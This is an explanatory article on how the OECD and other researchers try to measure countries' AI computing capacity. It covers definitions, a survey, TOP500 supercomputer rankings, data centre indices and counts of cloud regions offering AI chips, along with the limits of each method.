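# How the OECD measures AI computing capacity by country

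## What the OECD set out to measure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris, best known for statistics that governments use to compare their economies. Since 2021 it has tried to measure how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) each country has. Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Compute is the most tangible of the three, since it consists largely of chips, servers, cables and the buildings that house them, so it might seem the easiest to count.

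Governments began investing in AI computing capacity without measuring how much they had. In January 2021, Karine Perset, administrator of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), said in VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs* that nothing helped member countries assess what they had or needed. She said some were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments", and estimated that about 80 countries already had something like a national AI strategy. Two years later, the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023, "the Blueprint") opened with the finding that still no country had sufficient data on its AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it. The abstract that the OECD posted in February 2023 put this more bluntly, without the word "sufficient".

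### The expert group and its task

In October 2020, the OECD's one-page concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020) proposed starting a dedicated group in late 2020 or early 2021. ONE AI is the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, an informal body of people from government, business, universities and civil society. It advises the OECD working party on AI governance, where national officials sit, and has no authority of its own. Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021) reported that in late January 2021 the OECD was still recruiting members for the task force and hoped to have a first framework by that autumn. The task force began meeting regularly in April.

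Keith Strier, then vice president for worldwide AI initiatives at the chip company NVIDIA, led the group from the start. When the Blueprint appeared, his co-chairs were Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath of the United Kingdom's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The earlier co-chairs were Jennifer Tyldesley of the same department; Sana Khareghani, former head of the UK Office for AI; and Satoshi Matsuoka, director of Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science.

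The group was originally planned for up to 30 people. By February 2023 it had about 60 co-chairs, members and observers. Sixteen were listed under business, including employees of Intel, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services. The OECD had good reason to invite suppliers, who know better than anyone what they have sold and installed, but suppliers also stand to gain whenever a government concludes that it has too little compute. Their presence did not solve the data problem, as the OECD still reported that a handful of companies dominated the market and that some figures on supply and demand counted as commercial secrets.

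The task force became the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, the name it had when the Blueprint came out. The OECD's *AI Compute* page now calls it the "Expert Group on AI Compute", while the OECD's *AI Compute and the Environment* keeps the older name. Some member profiles use a third name, "AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience", including the OECD's profiles of Verena Weber, one of its senior economists, and Diego Duichi, a compute policy researcher. Duichi was not on the 2023 list, so the group still seems to be adding members. The profiles give no meeting dates, so it is unclear how often the group now meets. The OECD's profile of Keith Strier still describes him as co-chair, though he has since moved to AMD, an NVIDIA competitor.

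Strier's overview note, *OECD AI Compute Taskforce* (2021), is the clearest statement of the group's purpose. It lists three questions that a government with an AI strategy should be able to answer: how much AI compute the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for the country's aims. Strier promised a product for each question. The first was a framework for measuring domestic capacity, written for officials with no training in data science and not intended to be exhaustive. The second was a visual benchmarking tool, which could use only data that the OECD could obtain and keep tracking across many countries. The third was a model for judging whether a country had enough compute for a stated goal, such as carrying out a national AI plan or responding faster to natural disasters.

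These products require different data. Benchmarking countries requires the same measure for all of them, which in practice means a fairly crude one, while judging whether a particular country has enough compute requires detailed knowledge of who there wants it and for what.

The group also narrowed its scope, planning to start with data centres and supercomputers owned by government agencies and then move to state-backed "national AI clouds". It excluded military systems. VentureBeat reported that it also excluded commercial public clouds at first, a choice the OECD later reversed. Strier set aside "edge" devices (phones, cameras, vehicles and other connected machines outside the data centre), arguing that counting compute across trillions of devices was impractical. He also cited a prediction, without a source, that 80% of the world's AI compute would move to the edge within a few years.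 He left open the possibility of a later attempt and pointed to Folding@home, which links hundreds of thousands of personal gaming computers into one virtual supercomputer.

### What counts as AI compute

AI systems use compute mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model from data. For a neural network, this means finding values for its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the computer has to work through the data many times to find them. Inference runs the finished model on a new input, as when a voice assistant answers a question. One training run takes far more computation than one inference, and more memory, so developers usually train on large central machines. But they train a model only a few times, while its users may run it constantly for years. The OECD notes that inference typically takes more total compute over a system's lifetime.

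A country can need a lot of AI compute without training any large model of its own. Phones and other edge devices may meet part of that need, but the group had decided not to count them. Most of the available data was about training.

The group found no standard definition of AI compute and spent a year on its own, with eight meetings and interviews with more than 25 experts. In the result, AI compute means "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that people use to support "specialised AI workloads and applications in an efficient manner". Each part of the wording has a purpose:

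- *Stacks of hardware and software.* No single component runs an AI system. Processors depend on memory, storage, networking and software, and a count of chips alone leaves out much of what determines how well a system works.
- *Specialised AI workloads.* Graphics processing units (GPUs), for example, carry out many calculations at the same time, which suits deep learning. GPUs and other chips specialised for AI calculations go by the name of accelerators.
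- *In an efficient manner.* Ordinary computers can run AI programs too. What sets AI compute apart is that it does so with less time and energy.

The last of these is the weak point, because the group set no threshold for efficiency. The definition therefore leaves unclear whether a cluster of ordinary processors used full-time to run AI models belongs in the count. It also makes a small but significant change from Strier's note, which in 2021 defined AI compute by what its makers designed it to do rather than what people use it for. Use is closer to what a government wants to know, but it is much harder to observe from outside. The Blueprint defines national AI compute capacity more broadly still, as all the resources that *can* support a country's development and use of AI towards its policy goals.

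The OECD also concluded that an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute" had not been possible. Engineers have units for parts of a system, such as floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) for the speed of arithmetic and bytes for memory. But a cluster with fast chips and slow connections between them may have a high FLOPS rating and still do badly on a training job that spreads across all the chips, and how much the connections matter depends on the job. Benchmarks time a whole system on a fixed task, under strict conditions that may not resemble the machine's actual work.

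This was a setback for Perset's early hope of a single metric that economists could compare with income per head or inequality. Strier had already listed some fallbacks, but each has a drawback. Adding up the performance of individual systems would be as narrow as the benchmarks used, counting systems by class of performance would be less precise, and an index combining several inputs would depend on the weights its makers chose.

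### Whose compute it is

Even with an agreed unit, a national total requires a rule for assigning machines to countries. The Blueprint leaves policy makers to decide whether compute counts as domestic if a foreign company owns and operates it, and whether it does if it is located in another country.

Suppose the only accelerators to consider are 10,000 in a data centre that an American company runs in Chile, and 500 in Virginia that a Chilean bank rents. Chilean customers rent 2,000 of those in Chile. Chile then has 10,000 accelerators if they are counted by location, none if they are counted by ownership, and 2,500 if they are counted by use. If Chile reports by use and the United States reports by location, both national totals include the bank's 500 accelerators.

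All of these figures are correct. Location matters for jurisdiction and for the load on the electricity grid, and the OECD suggests that a country might consider compute "sovereign" if it is subject to domestic laws and regulations. But the American owner in the example could still stop expanding in Chile or give other customers priority, and a count by location would not show Chile's dependence on that owner. The bank, by contrast, has the computing power it needs today, but that computing power is subject to another country's law.

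Some computing capacity is hard to assign to a single country. In December 2020 the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco formed a partnership with Google Cloud that could bring AI cloud services to Saudi businesses, and VentureBeat cited it as a case the task force would have to decide. European states pool money for supercomputers through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC, so a machine in one country may serve researchers in several. The Blueprint offers no general rule for such cases.

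AI computing capacity is also hard to measure because the same supercomputers and data centres can run both AI and other work, such as climate simulations. The OECD found few estimates of the AI share. Google researchers put machine learning at less than 15% of the company's energy use in 2019–21. A large cloud provider that asked not to be named estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, split fairly evenly between training and inference. About 60% of that AI spending went on systems with accelerators and about 40% on systems with ordinary processors.

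Both estimates predate the boom in generative AI and are surely too low for today. The 60–40 division still shows that counting only accelerators would have missed a large part of what this provider's customers spent on AI. Counting all data centre capacity would have overstated AI use by much more.

### The Blueprint's framework

The Blueprint provides a structure for a national AI compute plan, not a formula. The structure has three headings: capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Effectiveness covers what a country needs to use its machines well, including skilled staff, suitable laws, research and affordable access. Resilience covers security, ownership, supply chains and environmental impact. Under these last two headings, the OECD mostly lists questions for officials to ask themselves.

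Capacity is the part that corresponds to Strier's original questions. Here the OECD separates supply from demand and the present from the future. To measure current supply, a government would take stock of its general-purpose compute, estimate how much of it can run AI, and break the total down by provider and location (data centre, cloud or edge). It would also estimate how much of this compute is available, since a fully booked machine counts towards supply but can't serve a new user. One indicator the group discussed, the utilisation rate of computing clusters, would measure this by comparing average use with total supply.

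Measuring current demand requires finding out which sectors use AI compute, for which applications, and whether they use it for training or inference. Estimates of future supply depend on forecasts of chips and software, and estimates of future demand depend on which industries or sciences a country expects to matter. The group wanted governments to keep monitoring supply and demand, because hardware becomes obsolete and new applications change how much compute is enough.

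How much computing capacity a country needs also depends on its policy. The Blueprint contrasts "scaling up", which concentrates money in a few large systems able to train the most complex models, with "scaling out", which spreads it over many smaller systems for teaching and ordinary research. Thailand and Indonesia have chosen to scale out, with government support for small AI clusters in universities. The same total capacity could therefore be enough for one country but not for another.

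This is a sensible way to think about the problem, but it falls well short of the sufficiency model that Strier had promised. A government that works through the questions will know what to look for but must still find most of the numbers itself. The OECD later worked with Oxford researchers to put part of the data framework into practice by estimating the supply of public cloud compute, as its paper *The geography of AI compute* explains.

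### The 2022 survey

To ask users directly, the group ran a public online survey in March and April 2022. It was aimed at people with some knowledge of AI compute, and 118 responded. The main text of the Blueprint calls these responses complete, but the annex describes them as partly or fully complete. The annex must be right, because far fewer than 118 people answered some of the questions.

| Question | Number answering | Answers |
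|---|---|---|
| Does your organisation measure how much AI compute it has? | 78 | Yes 27%; some metrics, but not regularly 22%; no 31%; don't know 20% |
| Does it have trouble getting enough? | 77 | Yes 52%; no 30%; don't know 18% |
| What are the top barriers to access? | 108 | Cost 44%; expertise 20%; availability 13%; suitability 5% |

About 21 respondents said that their organisation measured its AI compute, and about 40 said that it had trouble getting enough. Of the 77 who answered a question about spending, 37% did not know what share of annual costs went on AI compute. The results on measurement are more persuasive because even among people who knew the subject and chose to answer a survey about it, only around a quarter worked somewhere with proper metrics. The figure on access deserves more caution, since people who struggle to get compute have more reason to answer the survey.

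The survey cannot produce national figures. The group did not draw a random sample, and 64% of respondents came from organisations with more than 250 people. About 28 of the 118 respondents (24%) came from the United States, while about two each came from the United Kingdom and the whole of Africa. Even a larger and better balanced sample would not have produced national figures, because the published questions did not ask for quantities of compute. A university department with ten GPUs and a cloud company with a hundred thousand would each count as one answer. Companies had no obligation to tell the OECD what they owned, and the OECD had to use lists and statistics that others had compiled for different purposes to get numbers it could compare across countries.

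## Supercomputer lists and data centre statistics

The TOP500, the best known of these lists, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners or makers submit a result. It has appeared twice a year since June 1993, so it provides the same measurement for many countries over a long period, which is rare in this field. The OECD used it in the Blueprint to compare countries but warned readers not to take the results as a measure of AI compute.

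### How the TOP500 ranks machines

The TOP500 list does not define "supercomputer". The OECD notes that a machine of any design can qualify if it performs well enough on a test called Linpack. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the test consists of solving a dense system of linear equations, meaning one in which nearly every equation involves nearly every unknown. Supercomputers solve systems with millions of equations and unknowns.

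TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* sets the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve *n* equations at about ⅔*n*³, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the machine's speed. Ten million equations require about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, so a machine that solves them in 1,000 seconds has run at about 670 petaflops. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand times more.) The rules forbid methods that need fewer operations, because these would make a machine look faster than it is.

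Operators try problems of different sizes and report the best speed, which the list calls Rmax. The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical speed if the machine's processors never had to wait for data. Rmax can be far below Rpeak. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which covers the June 2026 list, the Chinese machine LineShine reached 2,198 petaflops out of a theoretical 2,736, or 80%, while Aurora in the United States reached 51% of its peak. The American machine El Capitan has a higher Rpeak than LineShine but a lower Rmax, so ranking by Rpeak would reverse the top two places. Rmax is the better choice for comparing countries because it is at least a speed the machine has reached.

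The TOP500 also lists each machine under the country where it is located, so JUPITER counts as German even though European states paid for it jointly through EuroHPC.

### Counting machines and adding up their speeds

The Blueprint ranks countries on the November 2022 list by number of machines and by the combined Rmax of those machines. China had the most machines, with 162, followed by the United States with 127, and 34 economies had at least one. By combined Rmax, China ranked third, behind the United States and Japan.

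| Country | Machines, November 2022 | Share of total Rmax | Machines, November 2026 | Share of total Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 127 (25%) | 44% | 163 (33%) | 38% |
| China | 162 (32%) | 11% | 18 (4%) | 12% |
| Japan | 31 (6%) | 13% | 46 (9%) | 8% |

In 2022 the average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. It accounted for about 0.35% of the list's total speed (44% divided by 127 machines), compared with about 0.07% for the Chinese one (11% divided by 162 machines). Japan ranked second by total speed mostly because of one machine, Fugaku, which had reached 442 petaflops in 2020.

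The newest list came out on 16 November 2026 and includes 47 economies. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the United States 163 machines and China 18, which puts China seventh. Germany is now second by count, with 47. The American machines have a combined speed of about 7,400 petaflops, the Chinese machines 2,357 and the Japanese machines 1,584. The shares in the table are these sums divided by the total for all 500 machines, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports as 19.57 exaflops.

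On these figures, the average Chinese machine is now almost three times as fast as the average American one, but only because of LineShine, which supplies 93% of China's total. The other 17 Chinese machines average about 9 petaflops, against 45 for the American ones, the same one-to-five ratio as in 2022. Without LineShine, China's share of the list's total performance would be under 1%.

### Machines that are not on the list

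China's count on the list peaked at 228 machines in November 2019. Since then, its operators have largely stopped submitting new machines, and old ones have dropped off the bottom. The nine-tenths fall in its count over four years therefore does not mean that China lost that share of its supercomputers. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several machines of about one exaflop or more but no longer took part. The list contained no Chinese machine of that class at the time, but seven months later China's LineShine entered it in first place.

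According to TOP500's announcement of the latest list (TOP500, 2026), China reported no other big system. A government that had used the list to track China's capacity would have seen a long collapse and then a sudden recovery, neither of which would have revealed much about what China had built.

The second large gap is in company-owned machines. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only cloud provider's machine in the top ten. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*, a comparison of countries, reports that Microsoft ordered 462,000 chips of the NVIDIA H100 generation in 2024 alone. Eagle has 14,400 H100 accelerators, equal to about 3% of that order. Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, was to have 2.5 times as many GPUs as third-placed Frontier, but it does not appear in the top ten.

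The entry requirement is low. The slowest machine on the November 2026 list runs at 2.86 petaflops. Eagle gets about 39 teraflops (0.039 petaflops) out of each H100 on Linpack, so a cluster of roughly 75 such chips would qualify. Microsoft's order for 2024 would in principle have made about 6,000 clusters of that size, twelve times the number of places on the list. But companies have little reason to take part, because running Linpack occupies a machine that could be earning money, and competitors can learn from the result what hardware they own.

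These gaps are probably the list's most serious fault as a guide to AI. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), another Russian trade report, includes an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history. Most of the new capacity for AI has clearly gone into machines that nobody submits to the list.

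### A test made for science

Even for the machines on the list, Linpack doesn't measure the kind of speed that matters most for AI. It requires the computer to store each number in 64 bits, a precision that suits physical simulations, where small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Neural networks need much less precision. Developers commonly train and run them with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and chips designed for AI do far more operations per second at these precisions than at 64 bits.

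TOP500 also publishes results from a second test, HPL-MxP, which shows how much numerical precision matters. Machines solve the same sort of problem but can do most of the calculations at lower precision, then correct the answer to 64-bit accuracy.

| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | Mixed-precision test (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 7,923 |
| El Capitan, United States | 1,809 | 16,700 |
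| Frontier, United States | 1,353 | 11,400 |
| Aurora, United States | 1,012 | 11,600 |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 135 | 3,300 |

On the mixed-precision test, LineShine drops from first place to fourth, and El Capitan is more than twice as fast. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from NVIDIA's B200 accelerators, has 6% of LineShine's speed on Linpack but 42% on the mixed-precision test. Comparing countries by Rmax therefore favours those whose machines were built for simulation. This could have a large effect on China's share, because LineShine supplies nearly all of China's total. The mixed-precision test is closer to AI work, but it still involves solving equations rather than training a model.

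The list also does not record how much AI work a machine does. Counting only machines with accelerators would be an imperfect substitute. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that such machines supplied 86% of the theoretical peak speed on the November 2025 list, but this filter would exclude LineShine and Fugaku, which have no separate accelerators. LineShine is the fastest machine in the world and accounts for almost all of China's total. The filter would also keep machines whose accelerators spend most of their time on climate models or, in the case of the two that the Italian oil company Eni owns, perhaps on geology. The type of chip indicates what a machine could do for AI, but there is no public record of how owners divide their machines' time between AI and other work.

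Adding up Rmax can also mislead because, as the OECD points out, a single job cannot run across several supercomputers, so ten machines are not equivalent to one machine with the same total speed. Eni's two systems, HPC7 and HPC6, total 1,049 petaflops, slightly more than JUPITER's 1,000, but a team that needs an exaflop for one training run could get it only from JUPITER. The sum is less misleading for a country that wants to serve many small projects, which the Blueprint calls scaling out, because small jobs can go to whichever machine is free.

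### Why the OECD used the list anyway

The OECD acknowledged most of these problems. It told readers to treat the count as "illustrative only", because submission is voluntary and a count treats all machines as equal, and it called the summed speeds a "preliminary and directional proxy metric". It also said that neither measure separates AI capacity from other computing capacity.

It argued for using the list on the grounds that operators increasingly update their supercomputers to run AI as well. If so, a widening gap between countries on the list could be an early sign of a "compute divide", in which some economies have the resources to build complex AI models and others do not. A rough measure might be enough to show the gap widening, provided its errors stayed about the same from year to year.

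China's withdrawal from the TOP500 list changed its count far more than any plausible change in its capacity would have, and the whole ranking has become less representative since 2022 as companies have built more machines that are not listed. The list is still a reasonable guide to large public research machines in countries that submit them, such as Germany, Japan or Italy, and a government can use it to compare what its scientists have with what scientists in those countries have. Absence from the list is less informative, because a country with no machine there may have no serious computing capacity or may rent all that it needs.

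### A dataset of AI supercomputers

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues tried to fix some of these faults in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). One of them, Lennart Heim, had contributed to the Blueprint. The team searched for public reports of large machines with AI chips, rather than waiting for owners to submit results, and combined them with existing compilations. They included a machine if its theoretical speed was at least 1% of that of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. Their dataset covers about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, including company machines such as Colossus.

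The country shares differ greatly from those in the TOP500. The United States has about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Companies' share of the total rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, which fits the suspicion that the TOP500, which lists mostly scientific machines, was becoming less representative of AI computing.

But the paper covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, by its own estimate. If the true figure is 20%, the known American machines make up 15% of the world total and the known foreign ones 5%, and the other 80% could be anywhere. The American share of 75% is right only if the missing machines are spread across countries in about the same proportions as the known ones. That is doubtful for China in particular, where owners of such machines have reasons not to disclose them. Epoch AI's figure of 71% for five American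 companies also suggests a large American share, but it measures who owns the chips, not where they are, and Epoch researchers worked on both estimates.

The dataset is also of limited use to governments outside the top few countries because it picks out the largest machines. The 1% threshold rises as the largest machine grows, so a mid-sized national cluster could drop out of the comparison even if it is still running.

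### Data centre statistics

Both lists include only individual machines that someone has chosen to describe publicly. Data centre statistics start from buildings, and could in principle include commercial capacity that neither list covers. The Blueprint's annexes review the available statistics and find little that a government could use. The International Energy Agency's figures were global and those from Cisco, the network equipment maker, were regional, so neither source showed how much capacity an individual country had.

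Counts of data centres were no better for this purpose, because they did not separate facilities full of AI accelerators from those that store company email. Like counts of supercomputers, they also ignored size, so a small server hall and a campus the size of several football pitches each added one to the total.

The expert group therefore discussed indicators that would require new data, including the utilisation rate, the number of data centres by owner and the cost of computing. Data on ownership would show how far a country depends on particular companies. Cost matters because local firms benefit little from capacity they cannot afford.

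These are good indicators, but nobody had them because only the operators know how busy their machines are, and some keep such figures secret. The OECD concluded that countries needed to expand their own data collection and measure AI compute separately from general-purpose computing. That depends on national governments, and even if they all agreed, it would take years to produce comparable figures.

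### The Tony Blair Institute's index

The Tony Blair Institute took a quicker approach by working with Omdia, a commercial research firm. It published its first comparison of countries in November 2023. The second, a year later, added 12 countries, including Chile, Egypt, Vietnam and Mozambique, for a total of 67. The index therefore provides much information about countries that barely appear in the TOP500.

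The Tony Blair Institute's index gives data centre figures by country, which the Blueprint's sources did not. The figures cover installed servers, floor space, spending on servers and the electrical capacity of planned data centres. In 2024 the institute found that 60% of the world's installed servers were in Europe and North America, which have 17% of the world's population. It counted 5,796 megawatts of data centres that companies had announced for the United States over the following three years, more than the known plans of all the other countries in the index combined, excluding China.

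The TOP500 systems are small compared with the American plans of 2024. Nine of the ten fastest machines on the June 2026 list have published power figures, and together they draw about 205 megawatts. The American plans came to 28 times as much.

Each of these measures has a weakness when applied to AI. Announced capacity may arrive late or not at all. Megawatts show how much electricity a site can supply, but the site can use it for accelerators or for ordinary web servers. Growth rates can mislead when a country starts from almost nothing. Israel's data centre floor space grew by 20,000%, to about 200 times its earlier size, but this figure does not show how large the total is now.

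A more awkward problem with server counts is that they can fall while AI capacity rises. The institute found that operators in Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada were replacing large numbers of inefficient servers with fewer machines suited to AI.

The index as a whole also measures more than capacity. For 2024 the institute dropped seven indicators and added four: expected growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, the availability of clean energy, and energy independence. The last three are conditions that help a country build or use compute. Including them makes sense for a government deciding where to invest, but it means that a country with few accelerators can gain points for having plentiful hydropower. The index also uses TOP500 data, which adds nine supercomputers to Germany's count, and the institute acknowledges that it therefore has the same gap in its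 coverage of China.

Of these figures, planned megawatts by country come closest to tracking the boom in commercial data centre construction, and the OECD now intends to add estimates of energy and capacity to its cloud data. But converting megawatts into AI compute requires knowing which chips the electricity powers, and for most data centres only the operator and its suppliers know that.

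## Counting cloud regions that offer AI chips

Public cloud is computing that a commercial provider rents on demand to any customer. In 2021 the expert group doubted that it could measure public cloud by country. In his overview note, Strier called the service "borderless", since a company in one country can run its work on machines in another. He suggested instead tracking how much governments relied on public cloud, using national AI plans that gave it a role, announced partnerships with cloud providers, and government AI work due to run on it.

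These data would have described policy rather than capacity, because a ministry can announce a partnership with Microsoft without any new accelerators arriving in the country. The OECD's 2023 Blueprint took a similar approach. Its list of possible indicators included cloud partnerships, providers' market shares and rental prices, but not where providers kept their machines.

By 2025 the OECD was counting cloud regions that offer AI chips. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method that three of the paper's five authors had already tried in October 2023.

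### Why public cloud, and how the method works

The OECD distinguishes three main kinds of AI compute provider: government-funded facilities, companies' private clusters and public cloud. It chose to measure public cloud partly because it is available to many users, including small firms, universities and public agencies, and because it is central to generative AI.

The other reason was that cloud providers publish what they offer and where, because their customers need to know. A cloud region is a geographic area that a provider designates, usually named after a nearby city. It contains one or more availability zones, each with one or more data centres. Anyone who rents an accelerator has to choose the region where it will run. Counting regions avoids the difficulty that Strier saw, because it doesn't require knowing where the customers are. It also defines "domestic" compute by location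 rather than by ownership or use.

The method has four steps:

1. *Choose the providers.* OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists the nine: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale from Europe. Together they receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud.
2. *List their regions*, using the providers' websites and the screens on which customers place orders.
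3. *Record the accelerators* that a customer can rent in each region. The answer for each model is yes or no.
4. *Add up the regions by country* and sort the countries into those that host chips fit for training, those that host chips fit only for inference, and those that host neither.

The OECD prefers this approach because it is reliable, transparent and inexpensive, and the data exist. Anyone can check a result on the provider's website.

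The important decisions come in the third and fourth steps. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) explain how they made these decisions for the October 2023 trial. They looked for five NVIDIA GPU models. They classed a region as relevant to training if it offered the A100 or H100. The V100, which dates from 2017, might be too slow for training but was still adequate for inference. NVIDIA had introduced the other two, the A800 and H800, to get round American export controls on China, and no region offered either. The researchers left out Google's TPUs "for logistical reasons", so they recorded a region as having no AI chips if it offered only TPUs or other GPU models.

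Any such list goes out of date quickly. The V100 was once NVIDIA's flagship, and a country can move from the training group to the inference group without any change to its machines. The OECD's later data, collected by availability zone, use a much longer list of chips.

### The 2023 pilot

The pilot covered only the six American and Chinese providers. They had 187 regions in 39 economies, and 101 of those regions were in OECD countries. Of the 38 OECD members, 13 hosted cloud computing fit for training, four hosted only computing fit for inference, and 21 hosted neither. The country table in *Compute North vs. Compute South* shows which members were in each group.

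| Public cloud in October 2023 | Number | OECD members |
|---|---|---|
| Chips fit for training | 13 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Chips fit only for inference | 4 | Chile, Mexico, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Cloud regions, but none of the five chips | 5 | Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland, Spain |
| No cloud region | 16 | All other members |

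Cloud providers can add accelerators to the data centres they already have in the five countries in the third row, such as those in Warsaw and Madrid, but they would first have to find a site in any of the 16 countries in the fourth row, such as Estonia.

Eight of the 13 countries in the top group (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Korea and Sweden) qualified through only one region with an A100 or H100. If the provider had stopped offering the chip there, five would have dropped to the inference group, and Israel, Italy and Sweden would have had no AI chips by this count. The United States, also in the top group, had 18 regions with A100s.

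Worldwide, 101 regions offered at least one of the five chips, and 52 of them were in OECD countries. China had 27 and the United States 22, so together they hosted almost half. But the Chinese regions mostly offered older chips. Nineteen had V100s, nine had A100s and none had H100s. Eight American regions offered the H100, and the only other one that did was in the Netherlands. China was therefore ahead in the number of regions with any of the chips, but the United States led by two to one in regions with A100s.

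Lehdonvirta and colleagues named the three groups the "Compute North", the "Compute South" and the "Compute Desert". The North had 17 members, including China, India and Singapore. The South had 13, including Switzerland, so the names match geography only loosely. The Desert is odder still, because it groups Norway with the poorest countries in the world. The researchers acknowledge that a rich country without cloud accelerators can build its own machines or use its diplomatic influence over countries that have them, while a poor one has few such options.

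### Does it matter where the machines are?

One objection to counting regions by country is that customers can rent cloud computing from anywhere. Denmark had no region from the six providers in 2023, but a Danish company could rent A100s in Sweden, which is also in the European Union. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from the researchers' own interviews with ten experts, three of whom worked for large cloud providers. The researchers heard that developers could usually send training jobs to American regions without much loss of performance. One interviewee said that very few customers did groundbreaking AI development, so providers had no reason to spread their best machines around the world.

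The OECD's first reply is that distance adds latency, the delay while data travels between the user and the machine. A voice assistant becomes annoying if every answer must cross an ocean, and the experts thought latency explained why V100s were more evenly spread than newer chips. But latency matters mainly for inference. A distant data centre barely slows a training job that takes weeks, so latency does little to justify the pilot's most prominent distinction, between countries with training chips and countries without them.

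The second reply is that data centres can bring jobs, investment and new firms to the places that host them. But they also use a lot of energy, water and land, as Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu point out in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). A count of regions does not show whether the host country gains on balance.

The third reply, legal jurisdiction, is the most persuasive. A government can enforce its rules on a data centre within its borders far more easily than on one abroad, where another state may contest them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* gives the example of a country that requires an audit of algorithms and data before it allows training to start. Location also matters for data that cannot legally leave a territory. One interviewee said some European organisations, including public ones, needed to train large models on such data.

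Even so, the more easily customers can leave, the less power a government has over the data centres it hosts. If Ireland alone demanded audits, a developer could train the same model in Virginia. Governments would have more power if many host countries adopted similar rules, or if AI chips were so scarce that developers had to use them wherever they were available.

People who rent from abroad may also get worse terms. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development* describes start-ups in Kenya that rent overseas capacity and work at night, when it costs less. They have access to AI compute, although the region count shows none in Kenya. The count is therefore a poor guide to the compute a country's researchers and businesses can use, and a better guide to what its government can regulate.

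### Quantity, private clusters and public machines

The most serious limitation of this count is that it ignores size, as do the counts of supercomputers and data centres. It records whether a region offers a chip, but not how many chips the region has. The experts said that quantities varied widely between regions, and that some regions had so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers could use them, or customers could train only models of limited size. None would or could give a figure, because cloud providers treat these numbers as highly confidential.

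The experts generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more GPUs of any given type than a region elsewhere. The researchers concluded that counting the chips in each region would probably widen the gaps they had found. This is plausible, but it rests on the opinions of ten people from the researchers' own professional networks. The experts also thought that Chinese regions might have more V100s to make up for the chip's lower speed.

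Governments could get the missing numbers by requiring data centre operators to report them. Norway has made operators register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. If other countries did the same, the OECD could add quantities to its list of locations for the countries that agreed to share them.

The count excludes private clusters. In early 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company was investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s. Those chips would not add a region to the count. A company may also build a cluster for its own use and rent it out later, when it has newer machines, so a country's count could rise even if the country gained no chips.

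The method also leaves out government machines. Finland is in the Compute Desert, with no cloud accelerators according to the pilot, but it has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The GPUs are made by AMD, so they would not have matched the list of five chips even if LUMI had been a cloud service.

In *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (2026), a paper for the German foundation FES, Leevi Saari and Boxi Wu argue that Europe uses public supercomputers such as LUMI for training but then depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for inference. They examine 19 smaller European companies that specialise in AI cloud services and might offer an alternative. The OECD's method misses most of these companies because its list includes only three European providers.

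### Who owns the data centres and who makes the chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the census with all nine providers and also examined the nationality of each region's data-centre owner and accelerator supplier. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, 132 of them with accelerators. The regions with accelerators were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips fit for training and nine had chips fit only for inference.

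The Decoder gives the same 132 regions by the nationality of the provider, and the two sets of figures look very different.

| | Regions with accelerators on its territory | Regions with accelerators that its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe | 27 (EU only) | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

The EU has slightly more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States, but American companies own two-thirds of all such regions and European companies own less than 5%. European companies can run at most six of the 27 regions in the EU, so American or Chinese companies must run at least 21. American companies must also run at least 61 regions outside the United States.

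The last row has a zero because the researchers included no providers from any other part of the world. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local companies may add meaningfully to their home markets. But the row still reflects a real dependence on the large providers. Brazil, the only South American country with cloud accelerators in this census, gets them entirely from foreign companies on the list.

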